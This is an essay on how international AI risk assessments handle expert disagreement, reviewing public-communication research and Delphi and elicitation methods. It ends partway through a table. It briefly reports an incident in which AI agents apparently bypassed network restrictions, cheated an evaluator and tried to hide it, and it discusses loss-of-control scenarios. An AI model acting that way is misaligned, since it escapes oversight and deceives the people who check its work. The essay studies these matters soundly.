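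The International AI Safety Report 2026 states that "contributors differ on some points" but does not identify those points. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair or of any individual writer or adviser. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did. Readers can't tell where either of them would have changed the text.

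### What "some experts" leaves out

Loss of control is a good test of how these reports describe disagreement because experts disagree about it so widely. In this scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) said that some experts considered loss of control implausible within the next several years, some considered it likely, and some gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe.

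The 2026 edition describes two camps of experts, down from three in the 2025 edition. Some consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to merit attention, given its severity. The 2025 edition distinguished an expert who puts the probability at 3% from one who puts it at 60%, but in the 2026 edition both could belong to the second camp, even though they would probably want very different policies.

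The summary of expert opinion also no longer includes a time limit, so it can't show whether experts disagree about what will happen or only about when. Much of the disagreement between sceptics and concerned forecasters in the follow-up to the tournament was about timing.

Neither description includes the number of experts in each camp. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they aren't. The citations help readers find the arguments, but they don't show how many experts hold each view, because one prolific author can supply several of them and an expert who considers the whole subject silly may never write about it. The same edition includes forecasts of AI capabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute, so the writers weren't opposed to using numbers.

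The 2026 edition better explains why experts disagree. It traces the disagreement to three conditions for loss of control: AI systems must have the necessary capabilities, they must tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. It also gives two of the sceptics' arguments, that AI will never become capable enough and that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

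Those two arguments can lead to the same probability, but they respond differently to news. Here are two imaginary sceptics, with each probability assuming that the conditions to its left hold:

| | Capability | Harmful tendency | Opportunity | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that AI will be capable enough | 1% | 50% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Trusts monitoring | 80% | 50% | 1% | 0.4% |

If researchers built an AI system that clearly had the necessary capabilities, the first sceptic's estimate would rise to 50% × 80% = 40%, but the second's would rise only to 0.5%. A minister who knew only that "some experts consider such scenarios implausible" couldn't tell whether the news had refuted those experts without knowing how many of them rely on each argument.

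The chapter on jobs in the same edition comes closer to this. Some economists expect AI to have little effect on total employment, while others expect large falls in employment and wages if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute partly to two cruxes: whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. A reader can see which answer supports which forecast, but Bengio and colleagues still don't report how many economists hold each view.

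### The United States drops out

The United States had a seat on the advisory panel in 2024 but is not among the 29 countries listed in 2026. Bengio confirmed that it had commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition and declined to sign the final version. He didn't say why. The United States may have objected to the content, or may simply have been withdrawing from international agreements, as it did from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment.

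A signature would not obviously have committed the United States to anything, since the report states that it doesn't represent the views of any government. But the refusal is a loss to readers. If American officials thought, say, that a passage exaggerated the evidence on cyberattacks, a footnote like Tuvalu's on the cost of protecting forests would have let others check whether they were right. Instead, readers can tell that something happened only by comparing the lists of countries, which don't help them judge whether the objection was sound.

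### The UN panel's "broad consensus"

Under Resolution 79/325, the UN panel's founding document (UN General Assembly, *Resolution adopted by the General Assembly on 26 August 2025*, 2025), the 40 members serve for three years, no more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. But the resolution does not set a voting rule, define consensus or give members the right to a minority statement.

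The resolution also doesn't tell the panel to document disagreement. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says in its preliminary report that it has this duty, but it does little to fulfil it in the executive summary's discussion of control. The panel warns there that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, but doesn't mention that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is.

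Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings in a disclaimer that excuses them from endorsing every point. They presumably meant "unanimous". The slip is small, but it is in the only sentence meant to explain what they agreed to.

A week after the report was published, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel presents a "smoothed" consensus when its value lies in making disputes visible. They want the panel to state what threshold counts as consensus, explain how it handles minority positions, publish records of its deliberations, and set out competing views with the basis for each.

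The critics are right about the consensus. Forty experts from different disciplines must disagree about a good deal, and the panel acknowledges this in its disclaimer without identifying any specific disagreement. The critics slightly overstate that disclaimer, quoting the report as saying that no member endorses every point when it says only that no member is expected to. The panel also had little time, since it first met on 3 March and published on 1 July. The short schedule is a better excuse for the thin account of its disagreements than for the lack of a stated way to settle them.

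Tucker and colleagues also object that the report gives more room to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to inequality and the everyday harms of existing systems. They point out that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The contents list only partly supports their complaint. The section on human rights, information and democracy is about three pages long, as is the one on security, systems and the environment. But the critics' main point, which page counts don't address, is that the panel should explain how it chose and ranked its topics.

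They also asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings. The United Nations partly answered this in a press release that September, stating that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. If so, governments can't dilute a sentence as Saudi Arabia tried to at the IPCC. The United Nations doesn't explain in the press release or in its *FAQ* on the panel how the panel deals with disagreement among its own members.

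### Two readings of the Hugging Face breach

In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. According to the brief's web page, OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, with no human directing the individual steps. The panel treated the incident largely as evidence that training can give AI systems goals that conflict with what people want.

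Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, attribute the same events to a company's failure. In their view, the system did what its developers built it to do. They argue that the developers gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced the rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They favour holding companies liable, a remedy that doesn't depend on any claim about catastrophe.

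The panel considered this reading. The United Nations press release calls neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation" of the incident, before turning to the "more insidious and grave concern" that agents may adopt goals of their own. The brief also discusses civil liability, though it says that applying it to advanced AI raises difficult questions. Readers can't tell whether any of the 40 members would have ranked the two concerns the other way round. If a dozen would have, a government might reasonably start with liability law instead of alignment research.

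On the most extreme outcomes, the brief uses much the same wording as the 2026 safety report. As Tucker and colleagues quote it, some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and "no reliable estimate" exists. The critics think this wording lends support to a contested story about catastrophe. A simpler problem is that it omits existing estimates. The panel could have shown readers how wide the disagreement is by reporting the range of AI researchers' answers in the 2023 survey and adding that it had no confidence in any of them.

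The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published the brief as an advance unedited version and says it will list earlier versions beside any update. This may help, because readers will be able to see which sentences changed, though not who asked for the changes. The panel has since issued another brief, on how countries can build their capacity to use AI. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, attributes the findings to the panel as a whole and mentions no disagreement. The panel plans to publish its next annual report in time for a meeting of governments in May 2027, which leaves it a few months to adopt a procedure for dissent.

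### Agreement by design in Singapore

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes from a process rather like a Delphi study without the ratings. The organisers drew research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and similar documents, sent a draft to a steering committee of 14 and all the conference participants, and revised it several times in response to comments. The aim was to "synthesise points of broad consensus among diverse researchers".

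A process with this aim will tend to drop whatever people dispute. If a participant thinks a popular line of research is a waste of money, the organisers can soften or cut the passage, and either way readers won't see her argument. This is less worrying in a list of research priorities than in an assessment of risk. People can agree that companies should test their models for dangerous abilities whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% or 25%, so a list of priorities needn't settle that dispute.

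A consensus document can still record disagreement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (first edition, 2025) states that experts have reached no consensus on how likely loss of control is, and quotes the description of three camps of opinion in Bengio's report.

That quotation is also a reason not to count these documents as independent evidence. The Singapore organisers built on the International AI Safety Report, and four members of their 2026 steering committee (Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang) were chair or senior advisers of that report's 2026 edition. Two more of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel with Bengio. This overlap is not improper, since the number of suitable experts is limited. But a claim made in all three documents has not much more support than one group's judgement,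 and a view that failed to persuade these experts during one assessment may fail for the same reason in the others.

### Who gets invited

An assessment can record a dissenting view only if someone who holds it takes part. The UN panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 applicants. The United Nations lists the selection criteria as expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions, genders and levels of development. They don't include a range of opinion about AI risk. The 2024 rules for Bengio's report call for experts "across a breadth of views", but don't specify how to check for this.

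A small group can easily miss a minority view. Suppose 5% of suitable experts hold some view. A randomly drawn panel of 40 would have about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of including none of them, and a committee of 14 would have about a 49% chance (0.95¹⁴). If only 1% hold the view, even the panel of 40 would miss it about two times out of three.

In practice, panels aren't selected at random, and balancing a panel in one respect can unbalance it in another. The UN's limit of two members per nationality makes room for people who know how badly AI systems can perform in neglected languages. But it also leaves only two seats each for American and Chinese citizens, although companies from those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. An American or Chinese citizen who has seen an unpublished test at one of those companies is therefore less likely to be on the panel. The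 Singapore conference has a different bias, because people who attend a meeting on AI safety research presumably think such research is worth doing.

Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. These ties make it harder to trust that the panel's range of views matches the range outside it, though they don't show that anyone changed a finding.

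The selectors have to satisfy governments as well as scientists. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such a body needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and loses its authority when it can't balance them. Seats for every region help with legitimacy but don't guarantee that the panel includes anyone who thinks its central warning is wrong.

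### Suppressed or never offered

An assessment may contain no dissent because someone objected and was overruled, because someone disagreed but said nothing, or because no one who held the dissenting view took part. Only the first is suppression in the ordinary sense, though a member who stays silent because she expects to be overruled comes close to it.

The number of recorded dissents is weak evidence of how many people disagreed unless we also know how willing they were to go on record. The appendix to the interim report records one dissenter. We would expect that number if one adviser disagreed and was certain to say so in writing, but also if ten disagreed and each had a one in ten chance of doing so. The published reports don't contain enough information to distinguish these cases.

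Nothing in the public record shows that Bengio, the UN panel or the Singapore organisers suppressed a well-founded view. This absence is very weak evidence that they didn't, because a suppressed objection would appear in drafts, comments or minutes. In the IPCC's archive, readers can see that a reviewer raised a point and the authors rejected it. The articles by Tucker and colleagues show that some experts blame the company for the Hugging Face breach, but not whether anybody on the UN panel argued for that view and lost.

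## What published disagreement does to readers

The people who write these assessments could defend leaving dissent out. Most readers can't judge a technical argument about AI, but they can use the fact that experts agree. If they take any objection to mean that a question is wide open, a report that mentions one may leave them worse informed than a report that omits it. Suppose 97 of 100 experts accept a claim. A reader who hears only that experts agree may assume that all 100 do, which is off by three. If adding a page on the dissenters leaves her thinking that about 70 experts accept the claim, her estimate is off by 27.

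This seems to me the hardest version of the argument to answer, because it appeals to accuracy. Dissent can also be used strategically. A company that wants to delay regulation can quote the dissenters and leave out everyone else. And if minority statements attract attention, some experts will write them for that reason. Suppose 5% of panellists have evidence their colleagues lack, and all of them dissent. If 5% of the other panellists also dissent, about half of the dissenters have such evidence. If the prospect of a headline leads 30% of the others to dissent, only about 15% of the dissenters have it.

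### False balance and manufactured doubt

False balance means giving two sides similar space when the evidence, or nearly every expert, supports one of them. A journalist can do this with good intentions. Manufactured doubt means deliberately paying for dissent or publicising it to make a settled question look open.

After studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette makers funded research into other possible causes and promoted scientists who doubted the link. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that doubt was the company's product. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed that some of the same scientists later cast doubt on global warming. *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions* (Ding, Maibach and colleagues, 2011) cites research showing that organised opponents of climate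 laws tried to persuade the public that climate scientists widely disagreed.

These histories show that interested parties exploit disagreement, but they are weaker evidence that official reports should leave it out. The tobacco companies didn't need a minority statement because they could hire their own dissenters. Hiding dissent can also backfire. In 2009, hackers released an email in which a climate scientist proposed keeping two papers out of an IPCC report. The report cited both, but opponents quoted the email for years.

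### When readers see the true count

An experiment on how published disagreement affects readers has to separate misreading from learning. Someone who thought all scientists agreed should become less sure on hearing that a fifth of them don't. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, separated the two by giving all participants the exact count of experts on each side before asking how much the experts agreed.

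He used four statements on which a panel of leading American economists had voted. Each of 393 people saw one statement and the vote. Some of them also read two short comments, one from an economist on each side. One of Koehler's questions asked for the chance that two randomly chosen economists would share an opinion, which anyone could have worked out roughly from the vote:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two economists share an opinion |
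|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant median wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

The two comments made people see much less agreement on the first two statements, but made little difference on the others. They also made people less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the first two to guide government policy. Koehler found something similar with film reviews. People who read the best and worst review of each film, as well as the tally, were somewhat worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones.

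So false balance affects readers even when the count is published. But the comments had no statistically significant effect when Koehler asked how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. Perhaps readers mostly retained the numbers but stopped seeing 93% as a large majority.

The economist who disagreed about taxi fares commented, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." This economist rejected the statement's claim about consumers' welfare but leaned towards the policy. Anyone who read the comment had reason to think that economists agreed about the policy even more than the vote suggested.

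Koehler doesn't know why the comments had this effect. People may forget that he picked the dissenting comment because it came from the other side, or they may see one comment from each side and assume experts are evenly split. If the second explanation is right, printing comments in proportion to the vote should help. A plain sentence about where most experts stand may also help. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, such a statement reduced the weight readers gave to climate change deniers.

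Counting experts is a good guide to climate change because most of them hold the view that the evidence supports. On the panel of ten, though, the lone dissenter has all the evidence the others have, plus her safety test. A report that gave her reasons as much space as everyone else's would be the most accurate one available, even though it would look like false balance to a reader who was counting experts.

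### A little dissent and less support

*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) describes a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans in which even modest amounts of scientific dissent reduced support for a policy. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen conclude that the public assumes a very high degree of consensus by default, and that a stronger consensus won't win more support unless almost no sceptics speak out.

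Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, give a more complicated account of this work, which they list as two experiments with 3,331 people. Participants read that different shares of experts agreed, such as 60%, 80% or 98%. Higher agreement increased support among people who already trusted scientists but reduced it among those who didn't, possibly because it confirmed their suspicion that scientists collude. A unanimous report may therefore put off some of the readers who most need persuading.

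I think these results are a better argument for mentioning dissent than for keeping quiet about it, though an official who cares only about passing a law might still conclude the opposite. If people assume that experts agree unless told otherwise, omitting a real split leaves them with a false belief. Support may have fallen just because people lost that belief.

### Uncertain numbers and quarrelling experts

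Gustafson and Rice's review covers 68 experiments with nearly 39,000 participants. It separates uncertainty about a number, such as a range or a probability, from disagreement among experts. In 17 of the 48 publications, telling people about disagreement made them believe the message less, find it less credible or be less inclined to act on it. The review found no positive effects from disagreement and no negative effects from numerical uncertainty.

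Those 17 publications are weaker evidence against publishing dissent than they appear, because the "negative" category is too broad. In more than half of them, the negative effects included people thinking that scientists were less certain, which is an accurate reading when scientists really do disagree.

Later reviews suggest that the damage is small. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 71 studies. Messages about disagreement increased perceived uncertainty by 0.41 standard deviations but worsened attitudes by only 0.12, which would move an average reader's attitude from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. Disagreement had no significant effect on credibility or on people's intentions. Unlike Gustafson and Rice, they found that numerical uncertainty also worsened attitudes slightly, though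 that result is based on only three studies. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, reviewed 28 studies and found no overall effect of uncertainty on trust in the source. Of those studies, 23 found no effect in either direction.

How a report words its uncertainty seems to matter more. In the first experiment of van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. On unemployment, some read only that 1,484,000 people were out of work. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". These were the average ratings over all three topics:

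| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not significantly reduce either kind of trust. The vague sentence reduced both, though its effect on trust in the writers disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger study of COVID-19 statistics, with 10,519 people. A range again left trust in the source unchanged, though it may have slightly lowered trust in the number. These findings count against phrases like "contributors differ on some points", which the International AI Safety Report used in 2026. Readers of such a phrase learn that something is wrong with the consensus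 but not how much.

Without context, readers may not know what counts as a wide range. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was didn't change significantly. Readers probably need to be told that a range of 0% to 70% for the probability of human extinction from AI is enormous.

It's also unclear whether these findings apply to the extinction range. The unemployment range reflects the limits of a survey, a kind of uncertainty that readers tolerate. The extinction range looks similar, but it reflects disagreement among experts, which readers dislike.

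Organisers of expert panels have an incentive to present disagreement as shared uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* discusses research in which half the experts said that studies linked aluminium to Alzheimer's disease and half denied it. Sources tended to be less credible than when all the experts agreed that the link was uncertain. (Another study in the same review found more trust in the medical profession when outside researchers raised the doubts.) So a panel whose estimates of AI risk are split between 0.1% and 20% can protect its reputation by agreeing that nobody knows, which is true but leaves out most of what its members think.

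Overconfidence can also reduce trust later. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study of messages about COVID-19 vaccines. When people learned that a vaccine worked less well than they had been told, they generally trusted the government's representative less, but the drop was smaller if the first message had expressed uncertainty. An AI panel that presents a single view risks a similar loss of trust if a minority of its members turns out to be right.

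### Is unanimity good evidence?

The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that a group's authority comes from the quality of its deliberation, and that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt it. They think a minority that the others can't dismiss improves the deliberation. They recommend that members accept a position as the group's own after a fair hearing, while some of them still openly disagree with it. An outsider who sees the minority can tell that somebody tested the majority's arguments.

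The absence of dissent in a report is informative only if the panel would probably have published any dissent it had. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that someone on a panel had a well-founded objection, and the published report contains none. If the panel publishes 80% of such objections, your probability should fall to 17%. If it publishes 5%, your probability should fall only to 49%.

Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner replied to this line of thought in 2015, arguing that some dissent damages science itself. Climate scientists have had to spend time answering poor objections, and personal attacks can make them reluctant to state alarming results, which would add to any existing tendency to err on the side of least drama. Biddle and Leuschner propose that dissent is harmful when wrongly rejecting the disputed claim would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks accepted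 standards, and the dissenters favour producers' interests over the safety of a public that would bear the harm.

This describes the tobacco campaign well, but it would be hard to apply to AI. The field has few accepted standards for estimating the risk of catastrophe, so each side could accuse the other of breaking them. Even the tenth expert might fail the test, since her evidence is an unpublished, unreviewed result. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that no one has found a reliable way to identify harmful dissent, and that trying to suppress it may discourage useful dissent. I find this convincing for expert panels, whose organisers choose the members and can ask all of them for their reasons, but less so for newspapers, which have to decide whom to quote.

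Beatty and Moore show why a careful person should respect a panel that reports its minority view, but their argument is weak on how readers actually respond. Many of Koehler's participants saw the full vote and still underestimated the level of agreement.

### Where experts really are split

No published experiments seem to test how people react to expert disagreement about AI risk. The closest work, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), is about agreement. It reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus indirectly increased support for AI research by making people think that scientists agreed. Those messages were about beneficial uses of AI, and support for research is different from support for regulation.

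Audiences may also treat AI experts differently from climate scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI science is causing unintended consequences. Political ideology predicted these views much less well than it predicted views of climate science. AI panels may therefore have less trust to lose, but their readers are perhaps less likely to side with whichever expert agrees with their party.

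The biggest difference between climate change and AI risk is how much the experts agree. About 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 experts from universities, industry and safety research, and found two camps on AI. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI kills everyone above 50%, while Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who are also prominent in the field, reject such fears. Printing both views in a report on AI risk is therefore not false balance. The opposing comments in Koehler's study did little harm where economists were divided, and a report that hid the split over AI would mislead readers about a basic fact.

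The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, has a page titled *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* The page calls the lack of consensus a sign of an immature field and advises readers to look at the arguments. That advice is reasonable, but it can't help readers of an official report that leaves the arguments out.

False balance is still possible on narrower questions about AI. If nearly all experts agree that a particular model can help with cyberattacks, giving a page to the one who doubts it could mislead readers, unless that expert has evidence the rest haven't seen. So a report needs to show how many experts hold each view, say in words whether that amounts to agreement, and give the reasons and evidence for each view. For the panel of ten, two sentences would do: "Nine of us put the probability at 2%,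 relying on the same published studies. One puts it at 29%, because of a safety test that the rest of us have not seen."

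## How to preserve and report the structure of disagreement

An organiser can write those two sentences only if she knows that nine of her experts relied on the same studies and that the tenth had seen a safety test. If she collected only numbers, she can't work this out later. Most of the work of reporting disagreement therefore happens before anyone drafts a report, starting with the invitations.

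### Before and between the rounds

*Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk by Morgan, an engineer who has questioned experts about climate change and energy for decades, recommends trying to learn the range of responsible judgement in a field. He therefore invites people from every major school of thought, whereas an opinion pollster would want a sample that mirrors a population. He has mostly relied on his own reading to identify those schools. That is risky on a subject like AI, where an organiser who finds talk of extinction silly may not notice that the people who take it seriously disagree among themselves. In addition to her own reading, she could ask each invitee to name the most capable person who disagrees with them.

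If an organiser deliberately invites ten people from a small school of thought to join a panel of 40, readers can't infer from their share of the panel how common their view is. She should tell readers this, and use a large survey if she wants to know how opinion divides in the whole field.

Each expert should then write down an estimate and the reasons for it before seeing anyone else's. Morgan asks for extreme values first and the best guess last, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. In his example, a colleague says that driving to the airport could take at most 45 minutes. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute trip that made him miss a flight and raises his maximum to 65, a correction that an online form with a single answer box would have missed.

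Morgan also likes to bring a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and has no reputation to defend. When an expert's answer conflicts with a published result, the junior researcher mentions it. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the result and changes the answer. More often the expert knows about it but distrusts how that research group calibrates its instruments. This is an easy way to distinguish dissenters who have overlooked the evidence from those who have a reason to discount it, since both can give the same numbers.

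Between rounds, organisers should circulate these reasons along with the averages, and ask anyone who changes an answer why. A short list of options would be enough: I misread the question, I learned of new evidence, I found an argument convincing, or I moved because most others disagreed. The last option has to sound respectable, or few people will choose it. Anyone who picks "new evidence" should name it. Even if some people hide their conformity, the list would at least separate corrected mistakes from other changes.

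The rounds should end when answers are stable. Organisers need to check this for each person, because a histogram can stay the same while several people swap answers.

### Delphi methods built for disagreement

In *The Design of a Policy Delphi* (1970), Murray Turoff assumed that a decision-maker wants an informed group to set out the options and the evidence for each, rather than make the decision. The panel in a policy Delphi therefore lists the issues and options, states its first positions, explores and then evaluates the reasons for disagreement, and finally reconsiders the options.

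Turoff had panellists rate each option separately for desirability and feasibility. Suppose two experts oppose a ban on training very powerful AI models, one because the ban would hold back medicine and the other because nobody could enforce it. On a single scale from "agree" to "disagree", they would both answer "disagree", but new technology for detecting secret training might win over only the second. Turoff also left the neutral point off his scales because he wanted panellists to think an issue through far enough to take a side, though they could decline to judge.

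Policy Delphis are designed to bring out opposing views, and Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024), in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, describe them as a way of capturing dissent. But they can also reduce disagreement. In 1999 Ellen Hahn and Mary Kay Rayens reported a two-round policy Delphi on tobacco policy with 30 former Kentucky legislators. In the second round the legislators agreed on 43% of the items that had divided them in the first, perhaps because they had learned from one another. Hahn and Rayens presented this as a success and recommended the method to campaigners as a way to build consensus.

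Petri Tapio's disaggregative Delphi keeps the groups apart in the analysis. In *Disaggregative policy Delphi*, Tapio (2003) worried that a careless researcher would pick scenarios that match his own views or oversimplify the material. He therefore used cluster analysis, a family of statistical methods for grouping similar answers. In his study of Finnish transport policy, experts gave probable and preferable futures for economic output, road traffic and carbon dioxide emissions from that traffic. He clustered their answers, then wrote a scenario for each cluster using its members' arguments. Two experts who expected the same emissions could still be in different clusters if they expected different amounts of traffic.

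This limits the researcher's freedom but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to decide how many clusters to look for and how to measure distance. For example, if three estimates of a catastrophe's probability are 0.1%, 1% and 5%, the 1% is closer to 0.1% in percentage points but closer to 5% in ratios, since 1% is ten times 0.1% and 5% is only five times 1%. Most clustering programs will also split a panel into two groups if set to do so, even when its answers are spread evenly. The clusters are more believable if they stay the same when the scale changes and their members share reasons as well as numbers.

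Schmalz (2020), whose guide to Delphi also uses cluster analysis, advises that projections dividing a panel may themselves be valuable results.

An argument-based Delphi is mainly meant to produce reasons. Experts respond to theses about the future and read one another's arguments for and against them. *Argument Delphi as a research method*, a Finnish study of the skills that managers will need, found that the method was good at bringing out different views. Its success depended especially on the choice of experts and the wording of the theses, since these determine whether opposing views appear at all. The wording is easy to get wrong on AI. Nearly everyone can accept "advanced AI will bring serious risks", including people who otherwise disagree, but "By 2035 a company will lose control of an AI system for more than a week" would divide them.

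Niederberger and colleagues also describe the group Delphi, in which experts openly defend divergent judgements at a workshop. The experts lose anonymity but get quicker replies.

All this takes much more work than a Delphi with tick boxes, because somebody has to read and sort the arguments. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wondered in 1964 whether they should have pressed their panellists harder for reasons, and most organisers since have published few of the arguments they collected. Software now makes the sorting easier, but a panellist who faces several hundred comments may well go back to looking at the median.

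### What kind of disagreement is it?

Once organisers have the reasons, they can sort the disagreements by what might resolve them:

| Type | Example | What might resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Does a financial crash caused by AI count as a catastrophe? | Rewriting the question |
| Fact | Did an AI system try to evade its monitors in a particular test? | Showing everyone the records |
| Forecast | Will monitoring keep up with AI systems until 2050? | Partial evidence now, and waiting |
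| Value | How large a risk is acceptable in return for new medicines? | Politics, if anything |

Definitions have to come first, since experts can use the same word to mean different things. Morgan reports an exercise in which members of a committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency assigned probabilities to words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000 among members. Members of a panel who all agree that an AI catastrophe is "not likely" may therefore still disagree widely about its probability. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, the paper behind Morgan's talk, treats relying only on such words as inadequate.

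Organisers can fail to record disputes about values because they don't look like findings. In an elicitation on two flame retardants, a few experts raised the ethical case for banning the chemicals without waiting for proof that they were toxic. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* says elicitation has the advantage of giving such a point a hearing even if only one person makes it, and notes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than consensus documents suggest. The same experts complained that the questionnaire offered "very low confidence" but not "I don't know". A guess from someone who would rather have abstained may therefore look like a minority view.

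With forecasts, the next step is to find the cruxes. Morgan uses a card-sorting task for something similar. Each card names a factor that might affect the answer, and the expert ranks the cards twice, first by how strongly each factor affects the outcome and then by how much it contributes to the uncertainty. An expert on AI might put computing power at the top of the first ranking and well down the second, because she thinks it matters a lot but is fairly predictable. She might put monitoring at the top of the second. If other experts put it there too and make opposite predictions about it, it is a likely crux.

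Experts sometimes disagree about the mechanism behind a risk. Morgan describes research by John Evans and colleagues, who asked health experts about the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde. The experts disagreed about the biology, so the researchers built probability trees in which each branch was a different account of what formaldehyde does in the body. Each expert judged how likely each branch was. Such a tree shows whether two experts give different risk estimates because they favor different mechanisms or because they expect different results from the same one.

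### One number or several

Morgan thinks it is generally better not to combine experts' distributions. He would rather display the range, since a combined distribution may represent nobody's judgement if the experts have very different models of the science. He objects most firmly to combining distributions when analysts would feed the result into a non-linear model, in which doubling an input does not simply double the output.

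One of his own examples is close to the problem of AI catastrophe. Kirsten Zickfeld, Morgan and their colleagues interviewed 12 climate scientists about a possible collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Eight gave a probability clearly above zero that a collapse would be triggered if the world warmed by 4 °C by 2100, and three of those put it above 40%. The chart in the 2007 paper shows each scientist's estimate separately.

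A minister has to make one decision about a flood barrier, even when two groups of experts disagree. If the panel won't combine its estimates, she or an official will do it in their heads, probably worse. This is a serious objection to reporting the estimates separately, and Morgan's advice doesn't fully answer it.

A policymaker may not need a combined estimate. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, suggests that when experts' judgements differ because they belong to different schools of thought, analysts may do better to run the assessment separately with each school. Suppose one camp puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 20%, and a safeguard would halve that probability. If the government values the loss at $1 trillion, the safeguard is worth $5 billion on the first estimate (0.5 × 1% × $1 trillion)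 and $100 billion on the second.

A safeguard that costs $2 billion is worth buying whichever camp is right, and one that costs $150 billion isn't worth buying in either case. The disagreement affects the decision only if the price is between $5 billion and $100 billion. In that range the minister needs a single number or some other rule, and the panel should give her a pooled estimate and the formula that produced it. She should see the two camps' estimates first, so she can judge whether she needs the pooled one.

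### Ways to print a minority view

An organiser who has kept track of the disagreement can publish it in several ways:

| Format | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Every expert's full distribution | The spread, any clusters and each person's own uncertainty | Readers need help with the chart, and it contains no reasons |
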